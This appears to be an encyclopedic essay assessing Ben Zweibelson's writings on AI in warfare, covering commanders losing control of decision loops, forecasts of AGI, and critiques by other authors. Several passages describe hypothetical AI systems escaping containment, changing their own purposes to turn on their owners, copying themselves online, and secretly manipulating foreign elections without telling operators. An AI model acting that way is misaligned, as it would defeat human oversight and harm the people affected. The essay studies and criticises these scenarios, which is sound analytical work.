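# Ben Zweibelson on AI Decision-Makers in War and the Loss of Human Judgment in Command

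## Zweibelson's writings on AI and war, and how his forecasts changed

Ben Zweibelson is a retired US Army infantry officer and military theorist who writes about what artificial intelligence (AI) may do to war. He argues that machines will first displace human commanders from military decisions, because people think too slowly, and that far more capable machines may later make decisions in war that no human can follow. Some of the machines he discusses already exist, such as defenses that shoot down incoming rockets while a person supervises, but nobody has built the more capable ones. Much of his argument therefore depends on how soon they could arrive, and his estimate changed sharply between 2023 and 2026.

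The author note to Zweibelson's *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged* (2023) lists 22 years of service, combat tours in Iraq and Afghanistan, a doctorate in philosophy and a first degree in graphic design. He ran the teaching of "design" for US Special Operations Command for seven years. He is a prominent figure in the military design movement, which borrows from sociology, philosophy and design practice to make officers question how they have framed a problem before they plan a solution. He has directed the Strategic Innovation Group at US Space Command since February 2022, according to Business of Government's profile *Ben Zweibelson, PhD, Director, SIG, U.S. Space Command* (2024). The note to his *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (February 2026) still gives that post, with the usual notice that the views are his alone.

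### The four essays

Marine Corps University Press published all four essays in which Zweibelson makes his case. Two appeared in 2023 as Parts I and II in one issue of its *Journal of Advanced Military Studies*. In Part I, *The Singleton Paradox*, Zweibelson borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's concept of a singleton, a single decision-making authority at the highest level of a civilization, and asks what happens if rival states race to build an AI singleton. He argues largely by analogy. For example, he recalls that the *New York Times* put the airplane 10 million years away in 1903, a few weeks before the Wright brothers flew. Part II, *Whale Songs*, takes its title from Elon Musk's remark that human speech will sound like whale song to future computers. In it, Zweibelson classifies the positions a person may hold in relation to a machine, from approving its acts to living under its rule.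 He calls the essay a "thought piece".

Zweibelson (2024), in *War Becoming Phantasmal*, draws on philosophy and military history to develop the idea of phantasmal war, a conflict that people cannot perceive or understand. The 2026 essay opens with a fictional story in which an American and a Chinese AI destroy each other in May 2030 and set humanity back to the seventeenth century overnight. It closes with another in which leaders of 27 nations swear that only humans control a new AI defense network, and a week later its operators are locked out. Between the stories, Zweibelson compares AI with nuclear weapons, cites surveys and benchmark scores, and proposes "techno-eschatology", a philosophy of war in which AI brings a final conflict or transformation that ends war as humans know it.

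None of the four works reports an experiment or original data. The stories can show that a chain of events is coherent, which has some use for planners, but not that it is likely. The Wright brothers' success shows that confident denials are sometimes wrong, but not when this one will be.

In the 2026 essay, Zweibelson cites his book *Reconceptualizing War* (2025) for much of his theory. New Books Network's page *Ben Zweibelson, "Reconceptualizing War" (Helion, 2025)* describes the book as a synthesis of rival "war paradigms", from those of Western industrial states to those of Marxists, terrorists and doomsday cults. In *Book Shelf 25-15 ~ How does Grok grok Reconceptualizing War*, the blogger RMN (2025) found the 742-page book "a tough slog". Another of Zweibelson's books, *On Technology & War*, returns to AI, quantum computing and space, again with science fiction vignettes.

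### War as a human invention

Zweibelson's essays share the premise that war is something people made up and keep going by believing in it together, as they do with money. Bullets and bombs are physical, but whether a given killing counts as war depends on common understanding. He borrows an example from the philosopher John Searle, in which a cocktail party in Paris gets so far out of hand that it kills more people than the Battle of Austerlitz, but is still a cocktail party because nobody took it for a war.

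Zweibelson says Western armed forces instead teach that war has a fixed nature and that only its character changes with technology and culture. He calls this outlook "Newtonian", a label he takes from the organization theorist Haridimos Tsoukas. Tsoukas used it for thinking in which people build an idealized model, assume that the things in it act to optimize certain quantities, and expect to predict the future by separating causes from their history. Officers who think this way look for an enemy's "center of gravity", apply "principles of war", and plan backward from a desired end to the means. Their approach doesn't account for emergence, which in complexity science means the appearance of properties that nobody could have derived from the parts. In one of Zweibelson's examples, steam power forced people to invent time zones, which no one had known they would need.

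Zweibelson reasons that if war is a human product, human thought has so far limited what war can be. A mind with different limits could conceive of war differently or replace it with something else. An institution that regards the nature of war as settled has no category for such a mind and will treat it as one more weapon that does what its user wants. He concludes that militaries therefore fail to picture a nonhuman decision-maker and plan for faster versions of the wars they know.

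Zweibelson's evidence for his charge against the military is weaker than his tone suggests. He points out that the word "emergence" appears nowhere in two US Army manuals that together exceed 680 pages, but this is evidence more of the Army's vocabulary than of how its staffs behave. His historical cases, such as the Army's defense of horse cavalry in 1939, show institutions slow to give up a cherished tool, which is a different failing from being unable to imagine a nonhuman commander. He also concedes that Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist at the center of the tradition he attacks, emphasized fog and friction and differed sharply from writers who reduced war to rules.

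The premise also has a difficulty. If a conflict is a war only because people take it for one, then a struggle between machines that no human recognizes as war is not a war in Zweibelson's sense. He comes close to this point in *Whale Songs*, where he asks whether war remains what it is once humans have no part in it, but he leaves the question open. The practical worry remains, since people could suffer from such a struggle whatever it is called. But the claim that war is a social construction shows only that war can change. Whether and when machines could change it depends on what they can do.

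### What he means by AI

Zweibelson takes most of his terms for kinds of AI from Bostrom. Narrow AI matches or beats people at specific tasks and fails outside them. His standard example is IBM's Watson, which beat the best players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Zweibelson writes that if one rule of the game changed, Watson could not compete until programmers adjusted its code. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he also calls strong AI, matches people across the full range of mental tasks, including improvising and learning as conditions change. Superintelligence greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every field.

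The decision loop is the repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and acting in which people and machines share the work. Meaningful human control, a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons, is the requirement that people understand, direct and answer for the use of force rather than merely approve it. A commander can have a formal role in the loop and still lack this control.

Zweibelson's 2023 essays mostly keep AGI and superintelligence apart. After giving dates for human-level AI, he reminds the reader that this is "merely human-level intelligence, not superintelligence", though he expects the step between them to be quick. In 2026 he begins his main argument by defining both as an intellect that greatly exceeds human abilities. Much later in the same essay, he writes that getting from AGI to a superintelligent singleton might take less than a year, which makes sense only if they are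 different things. When both share one definition, evidence that a machine can do a professional's work can be mistaken for evidence of a machine whose plans no professional could understand.

### From "decades away" to 2027–30

In *Whale Songs*, Zweibelson describes general AI as "decades away, if ever possible" and expects human operators to dominate battlefield decisions for another decade or two. In the companion essay, he calls much of the panic about robot overlords irrational and credits Bostrom with estimating a 10 percent chance that human-level machine intelligence arrives by 2030 and a 90 percent chance by 2100.

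Bostrom's book drew on a survey that he ran with the philosopher Vincent Müller in 2012 and 2013. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, describe how they wrote to about 550 people in four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in conferences on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited authors in the field. They received 170 answers. They asked by what year respondents saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of a machine able to do most human jobs no worse than an ordinary person does them, on the assumption that science continued without major disruption. Set beside their results, Zweibelson's dates look like this:

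| Where the dates appear | 10 percent chance | 50 percent chance | 90 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, median of all answers | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Zweibelson, *The Singleton Paradox* | 2030 | not given | 2100 |
| Zweibelson, endnote to *Whale Songs* | "the next decade" | 2040–50 | 2065–93 |

The later two ranges in the endnote exactly match the spread of medians across the four groups, but the 10 percent figure does not. The groups' medians for it ran from 2020 to 2024, so the "next decade" that respondents had in mind was nearly over when the essay appeared. *The Singleton Paradox* gives later dates than the survey at both ends.

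Even so, "decades away" was an ordinary view at the time. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which machine learning researchers, taken together, gave a 50 percent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, almost the same date as in a survey three years earlier.

By February 2026, Zweibelson no longer placed these changes decades away. He now calls 2027–30 perhaps the "most volatile and crucial window" humanity will ever have, and expects today's knowledge of warfare to lose its relevance in the 2030s or, at the latest, the 2040s. He allows that these estimates may be off by a decade or two. He does not revisit the dates he gave in 2023 or explain why he dropped them. Judging by his footnotes, the new dates appear to come from two 2024 works, Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* and an essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic.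 He therefore went from relying on the pooled guesses of many researchers to relying on the judgment of a few people close to the industry. Such people see new systems early, and some of them also profit when others believe in rapid progress. They may well be better guides than the old surveys, but Zweibelson does not argue this.

Merging AGI with superintelligence adds to the trouble because it gives both the same date. Müller and Bostrom asked about them separately. The median respondent gave a 10 percent chance that machines greatly surpassing every human in most professions would follow human-level machines within two years, and a 75 percent chance that they would follow within thirty. Among the most cited authors, the thirty-year figure was only 50 percent. These are old guesses too, and the gap may turn out to be short, but a forecast that assumes a short gap needs a separate argument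 for it.

### Two claims about what experts believe

In the 2026 essay, Zweibelson divides people into "boomers", who expect progress in AI to stall short of AGI, "doomers", who expect catastrophe, and "groomers", who think careful management can bring paradise. To show how common the boomers' view used to be, he cites the same 2014 survey of experts, writing that 41 percent answered "never" when asked when AI might simulate every aspect of human intelligence.

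That number comes from a different poll, which Müller and Bostrom reprint in their review of earlier work. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, 50 of 123 people chose "never". In Müller and Bostrom's own survey, only 4.1 percent chose "never" for the 50 percent mark, and 16.5 percent for the 90 percent mark. The true share of deniers may have been higher, since people who think the question is confused tend not to reply. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus refused to take part and called the questionnaire "a waste of time". Still, deniers were already a small minority of those who answered in 2012 and 2013, which undercuts the claim that they dominated until a few years ago.

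The claim about doomers is wrong in a different way. Zweibelson writes that one expert in three believes in an outcome that harms or eliminates humanity, but Müller and Bostrom report an average probability. Each respondent divided 100 points among five long-run outcomes, assuming that human-level machines would exist. On average, they gave 13 percent to "on balance bad" and 18 percent to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)", for a total of 31 percent. This average does not show how many respondents believed in a bad outcome, because it could come from moderate worry across the whole group or near certainty among a minority. The same respondents gave good outcomes 52 percent. The share given to bad outcomes also varied by group, from about 35 percent in the two conference groups to about 20 percent among the Greek researchers and the most cited authors.

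People who knew the field did take the danger seriously more than a decade ago, but this is a weaker finding than a third of experts expecting disaster.

### Humanity's Last Exam and the work of command

Zweibelson cites Humanity's Last Exam, a test of several thousand very hard questions from hundreds of disciplines, as evidence of what AI could do when he wrote. The best score was 8 percent when Phan and colleagues presented the test in *Humanity's Last Exam* (January 2025). Zweibelson gives scores of about 42 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 pro and 44.4 percent for xAI's Grok 4 with web search, and remarks that boomers can still stand "somewhat comfortably" on such results. They no longer can, since Claude Fable 5.2 scores 74.2 percent with tools, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

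Events have supported Zweibelson's 2026 view of the speed of AI progress more than his 2023 view. The scores also fit poorly with his description of existing AI as tied to narrow applications, because a system that answers expert questions across hundreds of subjects is not narrow in the way Watson was.

Command differs from the exam, where every question has an answer that the examiners already know. A commander works from reports that may be false, against an opponent who is trying to make them false, and has to weigh conflicting aims, such as taking a position and sparing the people who live around it. The exam does not test whether a model would notice that it was being deceived or hold back when it knew too little, or what an officer does with the model's advice. At 74 percent, roughly one answer in four is wrong, and an officer cannot tell from the score which answers those are.

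## His argument that faster machines will push commanders out of decisions

Zweibelson's argument that commanders will lose their place starts with the speed of machines, which was also the point of Musk's comparison of human speech to whale song. Zweibelson cites Bostrom's calculation that a copy of a human brain running ten thousand times faster than the original could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Nobody has built such a copy, but a person who has to approve each act of a fast machine already slows it down, and Zweibelson expects armed forces to tolerate this delay in fewer and fewer situations.

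### Four positions for the human

A person *in the loop* decides, and the machine does nothing important without approval. Zweibelson's examples include drone operators, remote-controlled bomb-disposal robots, and weapons that aim themselves but let a human decide whether to fire. He considers this the most common arrangement and, for legal and moral reasons, the most popular.

When a person is *on the loop*, the machine acts under their supervision, or pauses when it meets something its designers left to human judgment. A base's defense system, for example, may fire at incoming rockets on its own but wait for a person when something as large as an aircraft enters the airspace. Zweibelson notes that militaries have allowed this arrangement mainly where the risk of a serious malfunction is low.

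Most writers call the next position "out of the loop". Zweibelson prefers *behind the loop*, which suggests someone who is still present but lags behind events. He expects hypersonic missiles and drone swarms to push people into this position. His most developed example is a civilian one, Twitter, which carried more than 500 million posts a day when he wrote. Automatic filters removed spam and fake accounts, and human checkers followed behind the filters. He concedes that deleting spam is not the same as killing people.

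*Under the loop*, people live with the decisions of a superintelligent machine, or of humans so altered by technology that they no longer think as the rest of us do. Zweibelson finds the other three arrangements already in use, but not this one. This one describes who rules, whereas the others describe only who acts first in a given task, so an officer behind the loop of a missile defense system can still command the war.

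### From weapons to command

Zweibelson does not set out his reasoning as a formal argument, but it rests on three premises and a conclusion:

1. Machines outpace people in a growing set of military tasks.
2. Rival states will hand those tasks to machines to gain speed.
3. A side that keeps human approval will lose to a side that does not.
4. Delegation will therefore spread from weapons to command.

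The first premise is the safest, since no one can track a swarm or a hypersonic missile as fast as a computer can. For the second, Zweibelson mostly relies on the logic of an arms race, in which competitors "surely" will build whatever one's own side does not. In *Beyond Belief* (2024), Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras, professors at the US Army War College, offer more specific reasons. They argue that Russia and China have shrinking working-age populations, that authoritarian rulers fear their own armies, and that both states fear an American lead. The fear of an American lead applies equally to soldiers and generals. The other two motives are good reasons to replace soldiers but weaker reasons to replace generals, because no country is short of generals, and a ruler who fears a coup wants machines that obey, not necessarily machines that make decisions.

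The third premise has a longer history among American officers. Michael Saxon argued in 2015 that forces that include people in their decisions might find their machines "hopelessly outmaneuvered" by a fully autonomous enemy. Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, was blunter. Hill and Gerras quote him as saying, "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." Kendall would let people watch the machine but thought they would lose if they tried to intervene, which would leave them little ability to supervise it.

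*Whale Songs* contains a counterexample to this premise. Zweibelson describes how the Taliban spent years winning over Afghan soldiers and police by phone call, text message and personal visit, until resistance collapsed in the summer of 2021 faster than Western advisers had thought possible. He uses the story to ask what an AI could do if it held such conversations with millions of people at once. But the Taliban's campaign was slow and still beat a side with far better technology, so being faster can win an engagement but not necessarily the war.

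Zweibelson takes his conclusion furthest near the end of the essay, where he writes that the most catastrophic decisions might stay with humans "until perhaps an adversary signals they have given it to a superior AI". Such a signal could be a bluff, so a government might feel forced to hand nuclear decisions to a machine because it wrongly believed its rival had done so.

In the Cold War, the best test of this claim so far, faster machines did not push commanders out of decisions. When jet bombers cut the time available for warning, the United States built SAGE, a computer network that processed radar data for air defense from 1958. Zweibelson recounts this history and adds that humans still made the final decisions, despite the stakes and the time pressure. One reason may be that a state whose submarines can survive a first strike can wait before retaliating. Zweibelson could reply, correctly,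 that no computer of that period was fit to make the decision, so there was little temptation to hand it over. But his conclusion would then depend on how good machines become at judgment, which speed alone does not determine.

### Forty drones and a river crossing

A made-up example shows where the argument from speed is strong. Suppose 40 drones reach a base within 60 seconds and one person needs five seconds to judge each. That person can review 12, and the other 28 arrive unexamined. Four people could review all 40 if they divided the work perfectly, but 400 drones would require 34 people, and an attacker can add drones more easily than the base can add trained operators.

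In the second essay of their series, Hill and Gerras compare overloaded operators to the heroine of the television comedy *I Love Lucy*, who takes a job wrapping chocolates on a conveyor belt and, when it speeds up, hides the ones she has missed in her hat. An operator might approve drones in batches, accept whatever the machine recommends, or change its settings so that fewer decisions come up for review. A human is still formally in the loop, but the machine now makes the choice. Hill and Gerras add that such workarounds can be more dangerous than openly delegating decisions to the machine, because nobody designed or tested the system for them.

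Still, the example supports keeping a person on the loop more than behind it. If the system fires at anything that flies like a small drone and pauses for anything larger, and two of the 40 objects are larger, a person needs only ten seconds to judge both. The person can then focus on the cases where a mistake would be worst. Zweibelson describes the same arrangement for rocket defense, and it works until the exceptions also come too fast for a person to judge.

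Suppose, again for illustration, that a general must decide whether to send a corps across a river. Scouts need 24 hours to report, the staff needs six hours to compare plans, and bridging equipment then takes 48 hours to arrive. A machine that compares the plans in a minute cuts the total from 78 hours to about 72, or by less than 8 percent. Six hours can matter in war, but the general is unlikely to lose the campaign by reading the plan before approving it. A machine could help far more by finding a better plan, which requires good judgment.

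Zweibelson comes close to conceding this when he writes that no narrow AI can match people in situations that call for general intelligence, and that such situations still make up most of warfare. To extend from weapons to command, his argument must therefore also assume that machines will come to judge better than people do, an assumption that depends on his forecasts of AGI.

### Could a machine judge better than a commander?

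In an essay for the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, James Johnson argues that machines cannot reliably support human commanders, "let alone replace" them. He fears that states will automate the decision loop anyway and so create an "AI commander" that nobody intended. He imagines a war over Taiwan in 2027 in which a swarm of Chinese drones, out of radio range and low on battery power, receives a report of an approaching American carrier group and attacks without human approval. The United States strikes back at a base that houses Chinese nuclear submarines, and the exchange ends with a nuclear explosion high above the sea off Hawaii.

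Johnson's remedy is to limit what machines may decide and keep human approval for critical strategic choices. Zweibelson's essay offers a reply: states under competitive pressure may delegate whether or not the machines are reliable. Johnson's own story supports this, since the swarm takes over the decision when its radio link fails, and no one in the story has judged it a good commander. But armies that hand command to bad machines should lose to armies that do not, and competition would then discourage delegation. It would keep encouraging delegation only if the machines' faults stayed hidden until a real war.

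Johnson asserts that machines are unreliable more than he demonstrates it. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, offer a little evidence. They use the US Army's distinction between the "science of control", meaning procedures and information systems, and the "art of command", which includes experience, intuition and the ability to inspire soldiers. They argue that machines can help with the science, but that the art requires reasoning about unprecedented events, which a model trained on past patterns cannot do. In an exercise at the Army War College in July 2025, students had to propose a policy after a Chinese cyberattack, and the AI system they used never brought up Taiwan.

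The students didn't raise it either. The facilitator noticed the gap, partly from having seen student proposals change as Taiwan dropped out of the news. The exercise therefore shows the value of an experienced teacher more clearly than a difference between people and machines. In another exercise that month, a system running GPT-4o, a 2024 model, proposed a plan that ignored resource limits. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and it cannot show what newer models can do, let alone what no future model will be able to do.

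Hill and Gerras take the opposite side in the first essay of their War Room series *Meat Versus Machines*, disputing the belief that human intuition gives commanders a lasting advantage. They draw on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who held that experts develop sound intuition only where the environment is regular, practice is frequent and feedback is quick and clear. Generals almost never have these conditions, though firefighters often do. Hill and Gerras conclude that intuition is least trustworthy in the uncertain situations that people cite as the reason to keep humans in charge.

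This is a good argument against complacency about generals, but it doesn't show that machines will be better. A machine also lacks a long series of real wars to learn from, and simulations teach it only what their designers understood about war. Hill and Gerras answer that a machine can survive its mistakes and learn from them, which helps if the mistakes resemble those of the next war. They sensibly propose testing machines against human experts in hard, realistic exercises. Yet they also want developers to assume that AI will inevitably surpass human decision-making in war, even though the tests are meant to determine whether it will.

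Zweibelson would agree with much of their reasoning about competition but would disagree with their policy. They want the United States to lead in building "empowered" military AI, meaning systems that make lethal or other high-stakes decisions themselves. In *Whale Songs*, he warns against chasing new weapons without first thinking about where they lead, and he doubts that a machine with its own ideas about war would remain anyone's tool. But he gives little guidance to a government that shares his worry and also believes its rivals will not wait.

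A year later, in *Alien Oracles*, Hill and Dustin Blair, an Army officer, apply the case for AI directly to operational and strategic command (Hill and Blair 2025). They expect the best machine strategies to be the hardest to understand, like AlphaGo's 37th move against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a mistake. Commanders would carry out plans they could not understand. To build trust, Hill and Blair propose having several independently developed systems work on the same problem, much as artillery crews fire only when separate calculations match. A human would step in when the systems disagreed.

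The proposal is clever, but Go, unlike war, has fixed rules and a clear winner within hours, and systems trained on the same false reports could agree on the same error. Original plans are also a problem. Hill and Blair's example of a brilliant, baffling plan is Ulysses S. Grant's march on Vicksburg in 1863, which his subordinate William Tecumseh Sherman expected to fail. If only one machine in five produced such a plan, their check would flag the disagreement and pass the plan to a human who, by Hill and Blair's own account, could not understand it.

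### From witting to unwitting

Zweibelson charts people who work with machines on two axes. The first is whether they are *witting*, meaning that they understand what they and the machine are doing together. Unwitting people cannot, because the machine is too fast, is too intelligent, or does too many things at once. The second is whether they are *willing*, meaning that they accept the partnership rather than resist it. Hill and Blair's commander is willing but unwitting.

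At the top of the chart, where people still understand, success in battle makes them more willing to work with machines. Enemy successes, such as tricks that fool their own side's systems, make them less so. Over time, people who began as willing and witting drift downward. They keep cooperating, but the machine improves until they no longer grasp what they are cooperating with. At the bottom, superintelligent machines or altered humans rule over everyone else, who may feel protected or oppressed. Zweibelson assigns dates to each movement:

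| Movement on the chart | Dates |
|---|---|
| People understand the machines and become more or less willing to use them | 2030 to about 2050–70 |
| Willing people gradually lose their understanding | 2040–80 |
| Superintelligent or altered beings rule people who cannot follow them | 2075–2100 |

Zweibelson calls the chart "largely hypothetical" but suggests that the only uncertainty may be when these trends appear. He also allows that the worst case could be several centuries away. The dates for the middle movement come from survey estimates of human-level AI, which is an odd choice because a person can lose track of a machine that is merely fast, as the operator facing 40 drones does. The drift could therefore begin well before 2040 and without AGI.

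Machines may not have to be very fast to push commanders out of decisions. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes how a system that filters and ranks information shapes a decision before the human sees it. The officer keeps the authority to decide but chooses among options that the machine has already narrowed. Reports on the result can come through the same system, so the officer may judge the result by the same data that caused the error. This account of how people become unwitting is more convincing than Zweibelson's because it depends only on software that armed forces already use.

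### Who answers for a war crime?

Pushing commanders out of decisions matters for law because responsibility in war has depended on people knowing what they were doing. Zweibelson points to the Nuremberg trials of 1945–46 and says the laws of war hold commanders responsible, along with every operator "cognizant" of the act. He asks whether the weapon, its programmers or its operators should answer for a war crime if the weapon has full power to decide, and he leaves the question open. In his view, the systems of 2023 were too limited to raise it fully.

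His loop positions suggest how blame becomes harder to assign. A person in the loop approved the act and can be held responsible for it. A person on the loop can be held responsible for failing to stop it, if there was time. When people are behind the loop, perhaps nobody saw the act before it happened, and any blame has to go to those who built or deployed the system. If one of the 28 unexamined objects in the drone raid was a civilian aircraft, it would be hard to justify putting the operator on trial, because they were busy with the other 12.

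In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), Lukas Filler argues that the law already provides an answer, and compares the commander to a Navy captain who is asleep when the ship collides with another. The captain is still responsible, because responsibility comes with command. Similarly, a commander who authorizes a system to attack certain targets within certain limits delegates only the execution. Human control moves to an earlier stage, when people test the system, set its limits and review its legality. The officer who approved the rule for firing at small, fast objects would be responsible for the civilian aircraft, even though no one had looked at the plane.

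Filler argues that runaway superintelligence is a distraction from the nearer danger that commanders will use machines as a pretext for giving up their judgment. A confidence score and a record of completed checks can make a killing feel authorized when nobody has really chosen it, which he calls a "moral car wash". He argues that if responsibility then disappears, the institution has let that happen through choice or neglect.

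Annett and Giordano are less confident that moving control earlier keeps responsibility clear. They expect authority to spread across designers, commanders and operators, which makes it harder to tell who caused what. Filler can say who should be held responsible, but an investigator would still have to find out what each person knew.

Zweibelson's best reply to Filler is that setting limits in advance works only if someone can predict roughly how the system will behave within them, which an unwitting commander cannot do. Filler accepts this and concludes that commanders may not use a system in any setting where they cannot reliably understand it. Zweibelson would doubt that a frightened government will obey this rule. He can find some support in Filler's own account of how rivalry with China pushes the United States to field systems before it fully understands them. Both men see much the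 same pressure, but Filler believes disciplined commanders can resist it, while *Whale Songs* gives little reason to think they will.

### One drift or several?

In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) object that debates about military AI lump different systems together. They survey systems ranging from missiles to software that searches regulations, and show that a criticism of one kind often doesn't apply to another. When jamming cuts a weapon's radio link and it completes its attack alone, the main question is whether it will hit the right target. They note that a South Korean anti-tank missile learned from about 800,000 images, equivalent to less than ten hours of film at cinema speed, and ask whether that is enough. A decision-support system that recommends targets raises the further worry that officers will let it choose who dies. Software that predicts when an engine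 will need repair raises neither problem to the same degree.

This objection weakens the inference that automating weapons leads to automating command. Wood and colleagues point out that weapons able to select their own targets have existed for decades, including missiles that home in on enemy radar. Machines did not take over command as a result. The reasons for automation also vary. A drone maker adds autonomy to cope with jamming, and an intelligence staff buys software because it has more data than its analysts can read. Neither reason depends on having to act within seconds.

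Zweibelson could answer that he does separate narrow from general AI and that older weapons were too simple to test his claim. He could add that the pressure of speed appears in several kinds of system. Wood and colleagues themselves expect that a pilot directing a group of autonomous aircraft may come to look like a "temporal bottleneck". This is a fair defense of his worry about air combat and missile defense. To extend that worry to a headquarters planning a campaign, he would need separate evidence that officers there are giving up decisions they still have time to make.

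## His argument about superintelligent systems, war and the race to build them

Zweibelson's larger fear is a system so much more intelligent than people that they could not take decisions back from it, or even tell that they should. With less capable software, an officer who has handed over too many decisions can, at least in principle, switch it off and take them back. Zweibelson made this argument in 2023, when he thought superintelligent systems were decades away, and returned to it with more urgency in 2026.

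### The singleton paradox

Bostrom's singleton is a civilization's single highest authority. It could be a machine, a world government or a dictator, as long as it could solve every major problem of global coordination. In *The Singleton Paradox*, Zweibelson reasons that no ruler or ideology has managed this in more than 40 centuries because humans are not intelligent enough, but that a superintelligent AI might be.

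He distinguishes a singleton, which is an arrangement of power, from a singularity, a term the futurist Ray Kurzweil popularized. A singularity is an event, a burst of runaway change in which machines improve themselves, or people use technology to remake their own bodies and minds. Either could exist without the other. A million enhanced humans who had passed through a singularity would not form a singleton if they each made their own decisions. Ordinary people could form one without a singularity by setting up a world government.

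Zweibelson begins by arguing that people have chosen the purposes of every weapon so far, but a system that understood more than its makers could drop those purposes and adopt its own. A system built to keep one country safe might decide that the safest course was to govern every country.

States will race to build such a system anyway, because each fears that a rival will build one first. Zweibelson imagines the United States, Israel and China all coming close at the same time. The first singleton would have a reason to stop the others while it still could, perhaps by persuading their governments to give up or by starting a nuclear war. He thinks nuclear deterrence has held partly because the people on both sides share a human outlook, which a machine might not share.

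He then argues that the makers could not contain what they had built, because they would leave their own errors and assumptions in the design, which a more intelligent system could exploit. More generally, he doubts that a lesser intelligence can contain a greater one.

Finally, people would not know whether they were still in control. Ants in a museum colony cannot tell that they are not in the wild, and humanity might similarly live in a zoo without perceiving it. Leaders might still hold the keys to their weapons without realizing that the keys no longer worked. Zweibelson uses the word "paradox" loosely, but the central paradox seems to be that a state would build a singleton to make itself secure and, if it succeeded, could no longer judge whether it was secure.

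The step about containment is the least convincing as he states it, because a system with no connection to the outside world has few ways to act on it. But a defense system without access to data or weapons would be useless, and a government in a race would be under pressure to connect it. Containment could therefore fail because the system's owners connected it, which is easier to believe than that no containment could ever hold. Zweibelson also notes in 2026 that existing AI systems have tried to copy parts of themselves online.

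He also uses Bostrom's term "singleton" loosely. A civilization can have only one, yet Zweibelson often writes about rival singletons. He is then describing a contest between national AIs, one or none of which might become the singleton. To show that one of them would win, he would have to show that a small head start grows into an unbeatable one. Even if the first system tried to eliminate its competitors, it might fail.

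### Nuclear weapons and the case for striking first

In the 2026 essay, Zweibelson borrows Aschenbrenner's comparison of existing AI to the atomic bombs of 1945 and AGI to the hydrogen bomb, which followed seven years later and had more destructive force than all the bombs of the Second World War combined. Aschenbrenner's work also supplied some of Zweibelson's shorter timelines.

Zweibelson thinks even this comparison understates the danger. A nuclear weapon does only what its designers built it to do. If nuclear war destroyed humanity, the leaders who started it would be to blame. But an AGI could change its own purpose and turn on its owners without their noticing.

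He then asks what a government would do if it saw a rival about to build AGI. He argues that no one could match, deter or defend against a rival that had AGI, so the last chance to stop it would come just before it succeeded. He therefore writes that AGI may be the only emerging threat that "could justify nuclear first strike for some societies and groups". He calls the possibility horrific, and he is describing how a frightened government might reason more than recommending an attack. But he never says clearly whether the reasoning would be sound.

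Other writers have similar worries. The blogger thezvi, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, expects that countries facing a rival's superintelligence might consider preventive action, including war. MINT Lab's literature review, *AI in War and by the Military*, summarizes the strategy, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed, as deterrence by sabotage. Under it, any state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence could expect cyberattacks, espionage and possibly strikes on its data centers. A frightened government would thus have several options short of nuclear war, and Zweibelson gives them little attention.

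Suppose a government expects a 90 percent chance of ruinous retaliation if it launches a nuclear strike to stop a nuclear-armed rival's AGI program. If being ruined by retaliation and being ruined by the rival's AGI are equally bad, attacking makes sense only if the government is more than 90 percent sure that the AGI would ruin it. It would also need to know that the rival was close to building AGI, even though AGI research emits no detectable radiation, and that bombs would end the program. No government is likely to have such information. A leader could still attack out of mistaken certainty, so Zweibelson's warning is reasonable on this point.

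### Phantasmal war

Zweibelson's 2024 essay divides the history of war by who people believed was in charge. For thousands of years, people believed that soldiers did the fighting but gods decided the outcome. In the modern era, they credited or blamed generals and governments. Zweibelson expects control to be out of human hands again, this time because of machines people have made.

The people in a phantasmal war would not know it was happening. In past wars, the two sides often disagreed about what war was, but they knew they were in one. Zweibelson uses the game theorist Anatol Rapoport's example of the Danes who resisted German occupation in the Second World War, mostly without violence, and knew very well what they were resisting.

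Several of his examples do not require superintelligence. In one, two armed, autonomous spacecraft from rival countries pass behind the Moon, out of radio contact, and only debris comes out the other side. Neither government knows what happened or whether to call it a war. In another, an AI makes millions of small, untraceable interventions in a foreign country to swing an election or slow its economy, and decides not to tell its operators. The most extreme example is a fight between two superintelligent systems that lasts nanoseconds.

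By 2026, Zweibelson had come to see a society's ability to tell fact from fiction as the main target of phantasmal war. Armies would fail without a battle, because soldiers would no longer see any reason to leave their barracks. He suggests that this collapse of meaning could be "far more devastating than even nuclear devastation". This is hard to accept, since people who have lost their bearings may recover them, unlike people killed in a nuclear war. He anticipates the objection in an endnote and replies that an AGI could add nuclear weapons to its attack at any point, but that would be a different and much larger catastrophe than the collapse of meaning alone.

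The concept covers too much. Investigators could learn a good deal about the fight behind the Moon from the debris and the spacecraft's software. Secret manipulation of a foreign public is an old practice, and more capable AI could make it cheaper and harder to trace. Both are practical problems for armed forces, but no evidence could count for or against a war that people could never detect. An ordinary week would look the same in peace as in such a war, so living through an ordinary week gives nobody a reason to believe in either.

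### Techno-eschatology

In his introduction to a 1968 edition of Clausewitz's *On War*, Rapoport distinguished three philosophies of war. The political view, which he identified with Clausewitz, holds that states fight for limited ends, make peace and later fight again. The eschatological view holds that history is heading for a final battle that will end war. Zweibelson's examples are religious prophecies of Armageddon and the Marxist expectation of world revolution. The cataclysmic view treats war as a disaster that befalls people, like a fire or an epidemic.

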